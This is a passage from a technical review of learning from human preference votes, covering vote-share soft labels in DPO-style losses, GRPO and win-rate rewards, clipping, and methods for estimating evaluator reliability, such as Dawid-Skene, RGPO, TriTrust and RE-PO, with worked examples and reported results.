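| All votes, wrong link function | $1/n$ | $M/B$ |
| Majority labels, either case | $1/(n\sqrt M)$ | $\sqrt M/B$ |

These are growth rates without constants. In the second row, extra votes make the estimate of each pair's preference probability more precise, but the model still cannot fit that probability exactly, and the remaining misfit depends on which pairs are in the data. Majority labels do better in that row when panels are large and the number of pairs is fixed. But when the total number of votes is fixed, no row improves as $M$ rises above 1.

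Producing a pair also costs something. Suppose the derivative varies from pair to pair with variance $\tau^2$ even when preference probabilities are known exactly, and each vote adds sampling variance $v = p(1-p)$. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the average is $(\tau^2 + v/M)/n$. If a new pair costs $c_{\text{pair}}$ and a vote costs $c_{\text{vote}}$, the panel size that minimises this variance for a given budget is

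$$M^* = \sqrt{\frac{v}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{pair}}}{c_{\text{vote}}}}$$

With $v = 0.21$ and $\tau^2 = 0.02$, the best panel size is about three votes per pair if a pair costs as much as a vote, and about ten if it costs ten times as much, as a trial on a physical robot might. If a pair of text responses costs a hundredth as much as a human vote, the formula gives 0.3, so one vote per pair is best. Votes from AI evaluators are cheap enough that small panels can be worthwhile, but only if the evaluators' errors are independent.

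Other research mostly agrees. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones when the budget is large enough. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports related evidence from language models rewarded for agreeing with a majority answer. For a single prompt, the gradient from the majority answer had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the gradient from true answers, but over a large batch the two pointed in almost the same direction. Even among 76 prompts whose majority answer was wrong, the batch update improved expected performance on 82%, because the other prompts outweighed the bad label. This works when errors on different prompts point in different directions, so it can't be relied on to correct a bias that all evaluators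 share.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a reward model's training data gave almost no improvement, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a small model to beat the previous best open reward model. Careful annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. Choosing and checking pairs may therefore be a better use of a budget than collecting repeat votes or simply adding more pairs.

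Developers who keep only the majority label can collect fewer repeat votes. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a pruning policy that cut annotation costs by 35% and preserved more than 99.9% of majority labels. Soft labels don't allow the same saving, because the dissenting votes are part of the target. Estimating each evaluator's reliability also requires some repeat votes.

### Vote shares in the DPO loss

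DPO computes the predicted gap $z$ from the policy itself. Cho and colleagues keep that step but replace DPO's target of 1 with VPO's smoothed vote share, and call the result VDPO. Its derivative is again $\sigma(z) - \hat p$, which reaches zero at a finite gap. With β = 0.1 and a target of 0.60, this happens when the policy's odds of producing the first response instead of the second are about 58 times the reference policy's. With a target of 1, the derivative never reaches zero at any finite gap. In their training runs, DPO's gap kept growing while VDPO's levelled off.

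VIPO adds vote shares to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error and aims for a fixed margin. VIPO multiplies that margin by $2\hat p - 1$, where $\hat p$ is the raw or smoothed vote share, so a 0.60 share gets a fifth of the full margin. Even a raw unanimous vote has a finite target, the full margin.

The main experiments used Reddit comments. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, preferred each trained model's responses to those of the same model before preference training. Standard errors are about 2 points on Reddit prompts and 1.5 on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The middle column is conservative DPO, which gives every winner the same soft label, here 0.7, regardless of the votes.

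| Model | Test prompts | DPO | Fixed label of 0.7 | VDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Reddit | 52.9% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | AlpacaFarm | 55.9% | 49.6% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA 7B | Reddit | 42.1% | 48.4% | 51.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | AlpacaFarm | 32.7% | 52.1% | 55.4% |

On Pythia, VDPO's lead over DPO is within the noise. On LLaMA the lead is very large, but only because DPO made the model worse than it was at the start. The fixed label recovers most of that drop without using any votes, so most of the LLaMA improvement probably comes from giving the gap a finite target. The votes account for the remaining roughly three points on LLaMA. They matter more on Pythia, where the fixed label did worse than DPO.

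Using votes did not always help. With LLaMA on AlpacaFarm, VIPO scored lower than IPO, 51.7% to 51.9%. On a second data set, with GPT-4's scores in place of votes, VDPO beat DPO by 7.3 points on familiar prompts. But after a correction for response length, DPO was ahead on AlpacaFarm, 58.1% to 56.6%. These 2024 results come from two small models and are a starting point for vote-based losses. They mainly show that the loss needs a finite target.

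### Fifty reward models as a panel

Vote shares normally require several people to judge the same pair. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) avoids this requirement by training a separate reward model on each person's feedback and having the models vote.

Ji and Chen used data from an earlier study in which 50 people each watched an agent learn three simple video games and rated it continuously from −1 to 1. People's standards drifted, so near-identical behaviour could get a good rating early on and a bad one later. Ji and Chen therefore compared only clips close together in time. Each window of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds of play, gives 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating wins, but a difference of less than 5% of the rating range counts as a tie and gets a label of 0.5.

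Pref-GUIDE fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each person's pairs. In the second stage, Pref-GUIDE Voting, all 50 models score every pair, including pairs from games that the person whose data trained the model never saw. Each model contributes 1 if it scores the first clip higher, 0 if it scores the second higher, and 0.5 for a near-tie. The average becomes the soft label for a final reward model. If 30 models score the first clip higher, 10 score the second higher and 10 produce near-ties, the label is 0.70. The label preserves the vote margin but discards most of the information about each model's confidence, because any preference beyond a near-tie counts as a full vote.

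Agents were then trained on the final reward model without further human input. The study compared results using feedback from all 50 people with results using only the 15 with the highest cognitive test scores, whose feedback had produced better agents in the earlier study. In all three games, individual reward models beat the older method of predicting ratings directly when trained on the top 15, but with all 50 they fell slightly behind it in a treasure-hunting game. Voting did best in both groups, and in two games it beat rewards that experts had designed by hand.

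Soft labels also beat majority labels from the same 50 models in every game. Training one reward model on everyone's pooled data did better at bowling but not in the two harder games. Ji and Chen attribute this to conflicting labels on similar clips. But conflicting labels alone should average out, by the raw-vote equivalence, so the difference more likely comes from having every model vote on every pair with equal weight.

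Voting performed about equally well for the top 15 models and for all 50, which Ji and Chen take as evidence that it filters out poor feedback. However, their algorithm specifies 50 voting models, and they don't make clear whether the top-15 result used only 15. If both results used the same 50, we would expect them to be similar. Their count of winning votes from a hide-and-seek game is more informative. The top 15 and bottom 15 each made up 30% of the panel, and they cast 31.0% and 29.0% of the votes on the winning side, respectively. The two groups agreed with the consensus almost equally often, so there may have been little poor feedback to filter out by that stage.

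### From reward models to win rates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning a reward model's scores into Ψ, the weight on each output in the policy gradient. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage, which GRPO uses as Ψ. Subtracting the average cancels the unknown constant in the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the inflated scale that majority labels cause.

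GRPO's reward normalization can cancel the vote margin. With two responses, the higher-scoring one always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, whether the vote was 51–49 or 99–1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO with groups of two therefore depends only on pairwise preferences. Careful soft labels still help determine which response scores higher, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the gradient.

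Some newer methods drop the reward model and have an AI judge compare the responses in a group. A response's reward is its win rate, the fraction of the others that it beats. A win rate usually combines one judge's answers about several pairs, while a vote share combines several evaluators' answers about one pair. One could use both by averaging a response's vote shares against each of the others in the group.

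The case for win rates is that AI judges seem to be more accurate when comparing than when scoring. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on a simulated moon-landing task and found this for both. The stronger judge gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half the pairs it scored were ties.

A further argument for win rates, from *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that scores are fragile when an image model's outputs are all similar. The scores are then nearly equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. In the paper's experiments, scores rose while images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. Win rates should be less fragile because they spread from 0 to 1, but GRPO standardises them too. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do the win rates of 0, 1/3,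 2/3 and 1 that a consistent judge gives the same four images. Any improvement must therefore come from the judge ordering the images more accurately, not from the wider spread.

Training on win rates raised the score on the team's own image benchmark to 69.5, from 63.6 with the best model that assigns scores. But the experiment also switched to a different judge, which reasons before answering, so win rates may not account for the whole gain. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its comparison-based method won 41.8% of travel-planning tests, against 16.4% for GRPO with scores, but its judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the scoring judge saw only the answer.

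Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Tournament-GRPO*, using the same judge to either score or compare eight research reports per prompt. Comparing every pair takes 28 judge calls. They also tried knockout tournaments, which take seven calls each, and added up the wins over repeated tournaments. The untrained model scored 32.1.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
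|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, best method at each stage | 8 | about 11 hours | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Win rates led after one pass, but the best scoring method caught up after two. Three knockouts gave the best result in the table at the first stage and the worst at the second. Each row comes from a single run, so differences of several points may well be noise. The same model served as the training judge and graded the final reports, which favours any method that learns that model's preferences.

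Some comparison schemes need fewer judge calls. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares every response with one randomly chosen reference response, in both orders to reduce the judge's position bias. For eight responses this takes 14 calls, instead of the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a similar first round to seed a knockout tournament. On their travel tasks, the tournament did about as well as comparing every pair, scoring 32.5% against 32.9%.

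With any win-rate reward, the average over a group is always one half, whether the responses are excellent or terrible. The reward curve therefore cannot show whether training works, so developers need separate tests for that.

### Three kinds of clipping

A training program may clip vote shares, rewards and probability ratios in the same run, and the three operations protect against different things.

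When a unanimous vote share is clipped from 1 to 0.95, the cross-entropy loss reaches its minimum at a predicted gap of 2.94, the log-odds of 0.95, instead of continuing to fall as the gap grows.

Clipping a reward limits how much one output can influence an update. But votes do not determine the absolute level of reward-model scores, so the effect of clipping raw scores depends on an arbitrary offset. With a cap of 5, responses that score 6 and 9 both get 5, and the difference between them is lost. If the same model's scores were all 7 lower, they would be −1 and 2, and the cap would change nothing. Developers should therefore subtract the group average before clipping. Clipping the standardised advantage also avoids this problem, but Wang, Li and colleagues point out that it only makes steps smaller and still trains the policy on the same unreliable score differences.

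PPO, as Liu and colleagues describe, clips a ratio of probabilities. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an output divided by the old policy's. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho\,\Psi,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\Psi\right)$$

GRPO and the win-rate methods use the same expression with the advantage as Ψ. If ε = 0.2 and an output starts at a probability of 0.10, this term gives no further incentive to raise the probability above 0.12 when Ψ is positive, or to lower it below 0.08 when Ψ is negative. The limit is the same whether the votes behind Ψ were right or wrong, and it resets around the new policy with each batch. If bad votes give a good output a negative Ψ ten batches in a row, its probability can fall from 0.10 to about 0.01 without passing the limit in any batch.

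## Weighting evaluators by estimated reliability

Clipping gives a careless evaluator's vote as much weight as a careful one's. Weighting votes by reliability would be simple if a developer knew how often each evaluator was right, but preference data doesn't include the correct answers. Since the 1970s, statisticians have estimated reliability without correct answers by comparing people's answers with each other across many questions.

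### The Dawid-Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) studied patient records. Several doctors might take the same patient's history and record different answers, and nobody knew the true ones.

Their model, applied to votes on outputs, assumes that every pair has a hidden right answer, either A or B. Each evaluator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each vote for each possible right answer. The model also assumes that once the right answer is fixed, the evaluators' votes are independent of each other.

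A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy. Suppose an evaluator favours the output shown first, voting for it 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. If the first output is better half the time, the evaluator is right 70% of the time. A vote for the first output multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, while a vote for the second multiplies the odds in that output's favour by 0.5/0.1, or 5. An evaluator who picks the first output 90% of the time regardless of quality has a ratio of 1 in both directions. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), those votes then have no effect on the model's estimates.

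The simplest case has one accuracy per evaluator. Suppose three evaluators have known accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and each output is equally likely to be better. The first evaluator votes for A and the other two vote for B. If A is better, the first is right and the others are wrong, and if B is better, the reverse is true. The odds for A are therefore

$$\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.1\times0.6\times0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.036} = 4$$

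and the posterior probability that A is better is 0.8, even though the majority chose B.

Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which an evaluator with accuracy $a$ has weight $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. The first evaluator has weight 2.20 and the others have weight 0.41 each, so it would take six of them to outweigh the first.

### Estimating accuracies without the answers

When the accuracies are unknown, the model estimates them together with the answers, using a procedure called expectation-maximization:

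1. Guess the right answer for every pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each evaluator's confusion matrix from how often their votes match the guesses.
3. Use the matrices to calculate a posterior probability for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the posteriors in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The table follows this procedure for the same three evaluators, assuming that each has a single accuracy and that there are enough pairs for sampling error to be negligible. The last column gives the posterior for the first evaluator's choice when the other two disagree.

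| Round | First evaluator's accuracy | Others' accuracy | Posterior for the first evaluator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| True values | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The weak evaluators look good at first because their own votes help decide the majority. By round 6 the model's estimates go against their votes, but the procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", needs hundreds more rounds to get close to the true values.

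The likelihood is not concave, so EM is only guaranteed to climb to a local optimum, and a bad starting guess can lead to a bad answer. According to *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016), the original paper stated that the accuracy of its estimates was unknown. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) provided convergence rates decades later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) then proved in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that a spectral method, which uses the pattern of agreement between evaluators, gives a starting point good enough for a nearly optimal rate.

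### Confidence is not a preference share

The 0.8 in the example is the model's confidence that A is the right answer, not an estimate of the share of people who prefer A. Its log-odds, 1.39, measures the strength of the evidence, not a reward gap.

The difference grows with panel size. Suppose twenty evaluators, each with an accuracy of 0.7, split 14–6. The net margin is eight votes, each with weight 0.85, so the posterior log-odds is 6.8 and the confidence is 0.999. If two hundred such evaluators split 140–60, the log-odds is 68. In both cases the vote share is 0.70, which implies a gap of 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry model. Putting the Dawid-Skene posterior through the inverse link function instead would multiply that gap by 8 for the first panel and by 80 for the second.

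Passonneau and Carpenter's data shows the same contrast. They asked crowd workers which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 votes per sentence. For the verb "ask", trained students agreed only 45% of the time, yet the model was at least 99% confident about 83% of the crowd-labelled sentences. That confidence is reasonable for word senses, where a right answer plausibly exists and more votes help to find it, but when people have different tastes, extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how they are split.

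A developer who wants a reward gap needs a model without a right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an evaluator considers a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful vote is a random draw from the population, in which a share $p$ prefers A. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write the resulting probability as

$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \tfrac12 + \eta\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

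This is the earlier correction for random answers, with a separate error rate for each evaluator. If $o_j$ is 1 when evaluator $j$ votes for A and 0 otherwise, then $(o_j - \tfrac12)/\eta_j$ is an unbiased estimate of $p - \tfrac12$. Near an even split its variance is about $1/(4\eta_j^2)$, so the best weights are proportional to $\eta_j^2$, and the combined estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac12 + \frac{\sum_j \eta_j\left(o_j-\tfrac12\right)}{\sum_j \eta_j^2}$$

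Suppose the 14–6 panel consists of ten attentive evaluators (η = 0.9), who split 8–2, and ten casual ones (η = 0.3), who split 6–4. The formula gives a preference probability of 0.83 and a gap of 1.61, whereas the raw share gives a gap of 0.85. If every pair split this way, Dawid-Skene would estimate accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 for the two groups and give log-odds of 9.1.

The change from 0.70 to 0.83 comes mostly from correcting for coin flips rather than from the weights. Dividing the raw margin by the average η of 0.6 also gives 0.83 without the weights, but with a standard error of 0.17 instead of 0.14. The estimate can exceed 1 in small panels, so it still needs clipping.

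### Dawid-Skene in front of DPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which uses the Dawid-Skene model to clean preference data before DPO. RGPO allows three answers, including a tie, so each evaluator's confusion matrix is three by three. It labels each pair with its most probable answer and discards those labeled as ties. An evaluator's reliability score is the probability that they vote correctly, averaged over the three possible true answers.

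A second stage decides how much each remaining pair should count. It ignores votes for a tie, weights the others by reliability score, and computes A's weighted share $q$. Agreement is then one minus the entropy of that share:

$$s = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The agreement score $s$ is 1 for a unanimous panel and 0 for an even split. The program multiplies the pair's DPO loss by $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where λ controls how sharply the weight responds to agreement. With λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, an even split gets 0.50, and a 3–2 split between equally reliable evaluators gets 0.51.

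Consistency weighting gives a 3–2 pair 58% of the weight of a 5–0 pair. Unlike a soft label, it leaves the pair's target at 1, so the gap still widens, but more slowly. The weight works like a learning rate for each pair and does not preserve the vote margin.

The two stages can also contradict each other. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first stage chooses A with a confidence of 0.8. If the second stage weights the votes by those accuracies, A's share is 0.9/2.1, or 43%. Agreement is then almost zero, so the pair gets nearly the lowest possible weight. Weights based on log-odds would avoid this contradiction.

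Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two data sets with several votes per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 evaluators, and they used 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The first number in each cell below is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The second is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions.

| Votes | Model | Untrained | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
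|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 30.3 / 36.9 | 35.6 / 43.7 | 38.3 / 46.6 |
| MultiPref | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1 / 74.4 | 50.8 / 78.2 | 52.0 / 77.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 30.3 / 36.9 | 28.8 / 35.0 | 31.8 / 36.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1 / 74.4 | 44.3 / 74.8 | 46.4 / 76.9 |

RGPO beat plain DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by two or three points. On HelpSteer2, though, DPO lowered both models' AlpacaEval scores, and the Qwen model still scored lower with RGPO than before training. RGPO helped most when combined with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut the Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9 to 6.1. With RGPO the score was 26.1, still lower than before training.

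An ablation on MultiPref with the Llama model tested the two stages separately. The new labels without the consistency weight scored 37.5 and 45.4, so they account for most of the improvement. The consistency weight with ordinary vote counting scored 35.8 and 42.5, about the same as plain DPO.

The most visible effect of the new labels is an increase in ties. The share of tied pairs rises from 12% with ordinary vote counting to 29% with RGPO on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Since RGPO discards ties, it trains on about 7,400 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,200. Huang and colleagues see this as removing ambiguous pairs, which is plausible, but any method of dropping close pairs may work as well as one that uses evaluators' reliability. They partly tested this by dropping the pairs on which evaluators had reported the least confidence, which produced about half of RGPO's gain on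 Arena-Hard and a fifth of its gain on AlpacaEval. A better control would drop the same number of pairs with the closest raw votes.

Discarding ties also wastes information, because a real tie is evidence that the reward gap is near zero. A soft label of 0.5 would teach the policy this.

HelpSteer2 has the more basic problem that it does not record who cast each vote. Huang and colleagues used a score's position in each record as a stand-in for the evaluator, treating all the first scores as one person's, all the second scores as another's, and so on. The six proxies got reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70 and had different scoring habits, such as higher averages or smaller margins. These differences show that the order is not random, but any systematic ordering would make the positions differ, even if each one mixed scores from dozens of people. The HelpSteer2 results are therefore weak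 evidence that RGPO can find reliable evaluators, though they may be fair evidence that its filtering helps.

### Trust that can turn negative

A Dawid-Skene model can use an evaluator who is always wrong, since the opposite of every vote is right. TriTrust-PBRL, a method for simulated robots, brings this idea to reward models. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each evaluator $k$ one trust parameter $\alpha_k$ inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

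$$P(k \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma\left(\alpha_k\,(r_A - r_B)\right)$$

An evaluator with a large positive $\alpha_k$ reliably picks the better output, one with $\alpha_k = 0$ picks at random, and one with a negative $\alpha_k$ tends to pick the worse output. The formula still includes the reward gap, so this model can recover gaps from votes, which Dawid-Skene cannot do.

Training adjusts the rewards and the trust parameters together. The derivative of the loss with respect to evaluator $k$'s trust $\alpha_k$ is $(\sigma(\alpha_k z) - o)\,z$, where $z$ is the predicted reward gap. Every $\alpha_k$ starts at 0.01. At that value, if the predicted gap is 2, a vote for A gives a derivative of −0.99 and raises trust, while a vote for B gives +1.01 and lowers it. If an evaluator votes by coin flip, the votes cancel out and trust stays near zero. If an evaluator's trust reaches −1, their vote for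 B changes the rewards exactly as a vote for A from an evaluator with trust of +1 would.

Hosseini and colleagues found that the basic version needed three changes. They limit trust to between −1 and 1, because it could otherwise grow until the logistic curve was flat and learning stopped. They also divide by the largest trust value, which prevents everyone's trust from staying near zero early in training. Finally, they reduce the weight of evaluators whose trust is small.

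The main tests had four simulated evaluators, each judging different pairs. Three always voted for the trajectory with the higher true reward, and the fourth always voted for the other. On two robot-arm tasks, sweeping an object into a target area and opening a door, trust in the fourth evaluator turned negative early in training. On the sweeping task, TriTrust's policy nearly matched one trained on the true reward, while a standard method that weights all evaluators equally failed to learn the task. Two methods that filter or blend suspicious labels did better than the standard one but worse than TriTrust. On a running task, TriTrust beat all three methods but did not match training on the true reward. When the fourth evaluator voted at random instead, its advantage was much smaller, and one of the filtering methods did about as well for much of the sweeping task.

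These results, averaged over ten runs, support inverting an evaluator's votes when they are consistently wrong. But such an evaluator is the easiest kind of attacker to catch. An attacker who voted honestly on most pairs and lied on a few would keep a positive trust parameter.

### Estimating whether each vote is correct

Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO) judges individual votes as well as evaluators. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, let η be the probability that an evaluator's vote is correct, and let $z$ be the reward gap that the policy currently predicts in favour of the output the evaluator chose. The probability that this particular vote is correct is

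$$w = \frac{\sigma(z)\,\eta}{\sigma(z)\,\eta + (1-\sigma(z))(1-\eta)}$$

RE-PO uses $w$ as a soft label in the DPO loss and then updates the evaluator's η towards the average $w$ of their votes. In log-odds the formula is simply

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = z + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With η = 0.9, the evaluator's reliability adds 2.20 to the gap the policy predicts. $w$ is 0.90 if the policy predicts no gap and 0.06 if it predicts a gap of 5 against the vote.

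As long as η is above one half, a low $w$ shrinks the update but doesn't flip its direction, although Cao and colleagues write that it does. The derivative of the loss is $\sigma(z) - w$, and $w$ is always larger than $\sigma(z)$, so every vote still pushes the policy towards the output it favoured. At a predicted gap of −5, the derivative is −0.05, compared with −0.99 for ordinary DPO, so RE-PO nearly ignores the vote.

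Here $w$ is a confidence, but $\sigma(z)$ can still be a preference share because RE-PO models the error-free preference as drawn separately for each vote. With η = 0.9 and a 14–6 split, the best fit for that pair is $\sigma(z) = (0.70-0.10)/0.80 = 0.75$, which corresponds to a gap of $z = 1.10$. More votes with the same split would not change this fit.

The main data sets did not identify evaluators, so Cao and colleagues treated all votes as coming from one virtual person. With a single η, $w$ varies only with the policy's predictions, so RE-PO discounts votes that contradict those predictions. This can work well. For example, one of the lowest-weighted votes, with $w = 0.04$, favoured an answer that continued into pages of irrelevant text when the prompt asked for a single number. But RE-PO also discounts votes that would correct the policy's mistakes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that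 a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence.

In those runs, RE-PO raised DPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama 3 8B. It improved results with all four preference losses tested on both models, although a fixed soft label for every winner did better in two of the eight cases. The seven-point gain on Mistral depended on starting η at 0.9, while starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave gains of two to three points. The main experiments used the best setting from this comparison, so three points is probably a better estimate of the gain a new user would get.

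On MultiPref, with a separate η for each of the 227 evaluators, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. The gains were similar with a second AI judge. No run on MultiPref used a single shared η, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing who cast which vote.

### "Most are right" and "most are inverted"

All these methods infer reliability from agreement, and agreement has a blind spot that some simple algebra exposes. Let $e_j = 2a_j - 1$, where $a_j$ is evaluator $j$'s accuracy. This is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a coin flipper and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If errors are independent, then for any two evaluators

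$$\text{agreement rate} - \text{disagreement rate} = e_i\,e_j$$

For accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the three products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. A developer who observes only these can solve for the first evaluator:

$$e_1^2 = \frac{0.16\times0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

Reliability can be learned this way without an answer key, but $e_1$ can be either 0.8 or −0.8. The negative solution has accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and reverses the right answer on every pair. Both solutions predict exactly the same votes, so no amount of data can separate them. Hosseini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model, in which reversing all the rewards and all the trust parameters leaves the predictions unchanged.

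The votes alone cannot determine which evaluators are right, so each method needs a starting assumption. Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote, and TriTrust starts by giving every evaluator a small positive trust. Both amount to assuming that most evaluators are right, and Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many adversaries the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated walker with five evaluators to show what happens near that limit. The table gives the walker's final reward for different numbers of votes.

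| Reliable | Random | Hostile | 1,000 votes | 5,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

With three reliable evaluators against two hostile ones, the method failed at 1,000 votes and succeeded at 5,000. With two against three, more votes made the results worse. The fourth row is more worrying, because the reliable evaluators outnumber the hostile one two to one and the reward still collapsed at 10,000 votes. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model can misdirect later data collection. Outnumbering the hostile evaluators may therefore not be enough when the rest of the panel is noisy.

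The algebra also assumes independent errors, which copies of one AI model violate, so that their shared mistakes look like reliability.

### What trusted answers can fix

A few pairs with known answers are enough to tell whether the estimated accuracies are inverted. An evaluator with an accuracy of 0.9 gets at least three of five such pairs right 99% of the time. Under the inverted solution, its accuracy would be 0.1, and this would happen less than 1% of the time.

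Estimating the exact level of reliability is much harder, because carelessness and a nearly even preference can produce the same votes. Cai and Li give an example in which 60% of a user's votes favour one model's responses. The user might be fully attentive in a population that prefers that model 60% of the time, or the whole population might prefer it and the user might be attentive only 20% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first explanation implies a reward gap of 0.41 and the second an infinite one.

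RE-PO's convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the policy already predicts true preferences perfectly, in which case it would have nothing left to learn from the votes. In practice, the starting value affects the reliability estimates. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues estimated that most evaluators' reliabilities were close to 1, and a higher starting value pushed them closer. Huang and colleagues estimated an average of 0.65 for the same data set. Their scores count ties and so measure something slightly different, but reading either paper alone could give quite the wrong idea of how good those evaluators are.

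Checking evaluators against an expert works only if the pairs are clear. If the population prefers A with probability $p$ and the expert does with probability $p_e$, Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the two agree with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 2\eta\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

When both probabilities are 0.95, a fully attentive evaluator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 agrees 82.4% of the time. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 70 checks. When both probabilities are 0.6, the agreement rates are 52.0% and 51.6%, and the same test takes more than 60,000 checks. On three of the four real data sets they examined, even an ideal test using the true preference probabilities needed 100 to 500 checks per evaluator. They remark that a company doing that many checks might as well have its experts label the data.

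Their alternative is to show evaluators some pairs twice. An attentive person should usually give the same answer again, even on a question of taste, so close calls distort the reliability estimate less, and the method needs no expert. But the test measures care rather than honesty, so a hostile evaluator who always inverts their vote would pass it.

Cai and Li instead propose checking chatbot users' attentiveness by showing them one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Experts first judge a few dozen pairs to measure how often the stronger model wins. Users who pick its response about half the time are probably not reading. In simulations with 400 users and 50 votes each, Cai and Li dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining votes. When the stronger model won 74% of the time, filtering raised the trained model's win rate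 over its starting version from 60% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have given 67%.

These simulated users were either attentive or careless, and none simply preferred the weaker model's style. A filter cannot distinguish such legitimate disagreement from carelessness, and filtering can change the result substantially. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent evaluators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

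### Evaluators with few votes

Even if the direction is settled and the errors are independent, estimating reliability requires many votes. In the three-evaluator example, the whole solution depends on a product of 0.04 between the two weaker evaluators. With 100 shared pairs, the estimate of this product has a standard error of 0.10, so it could easily be zero or negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 10,000 pairs.

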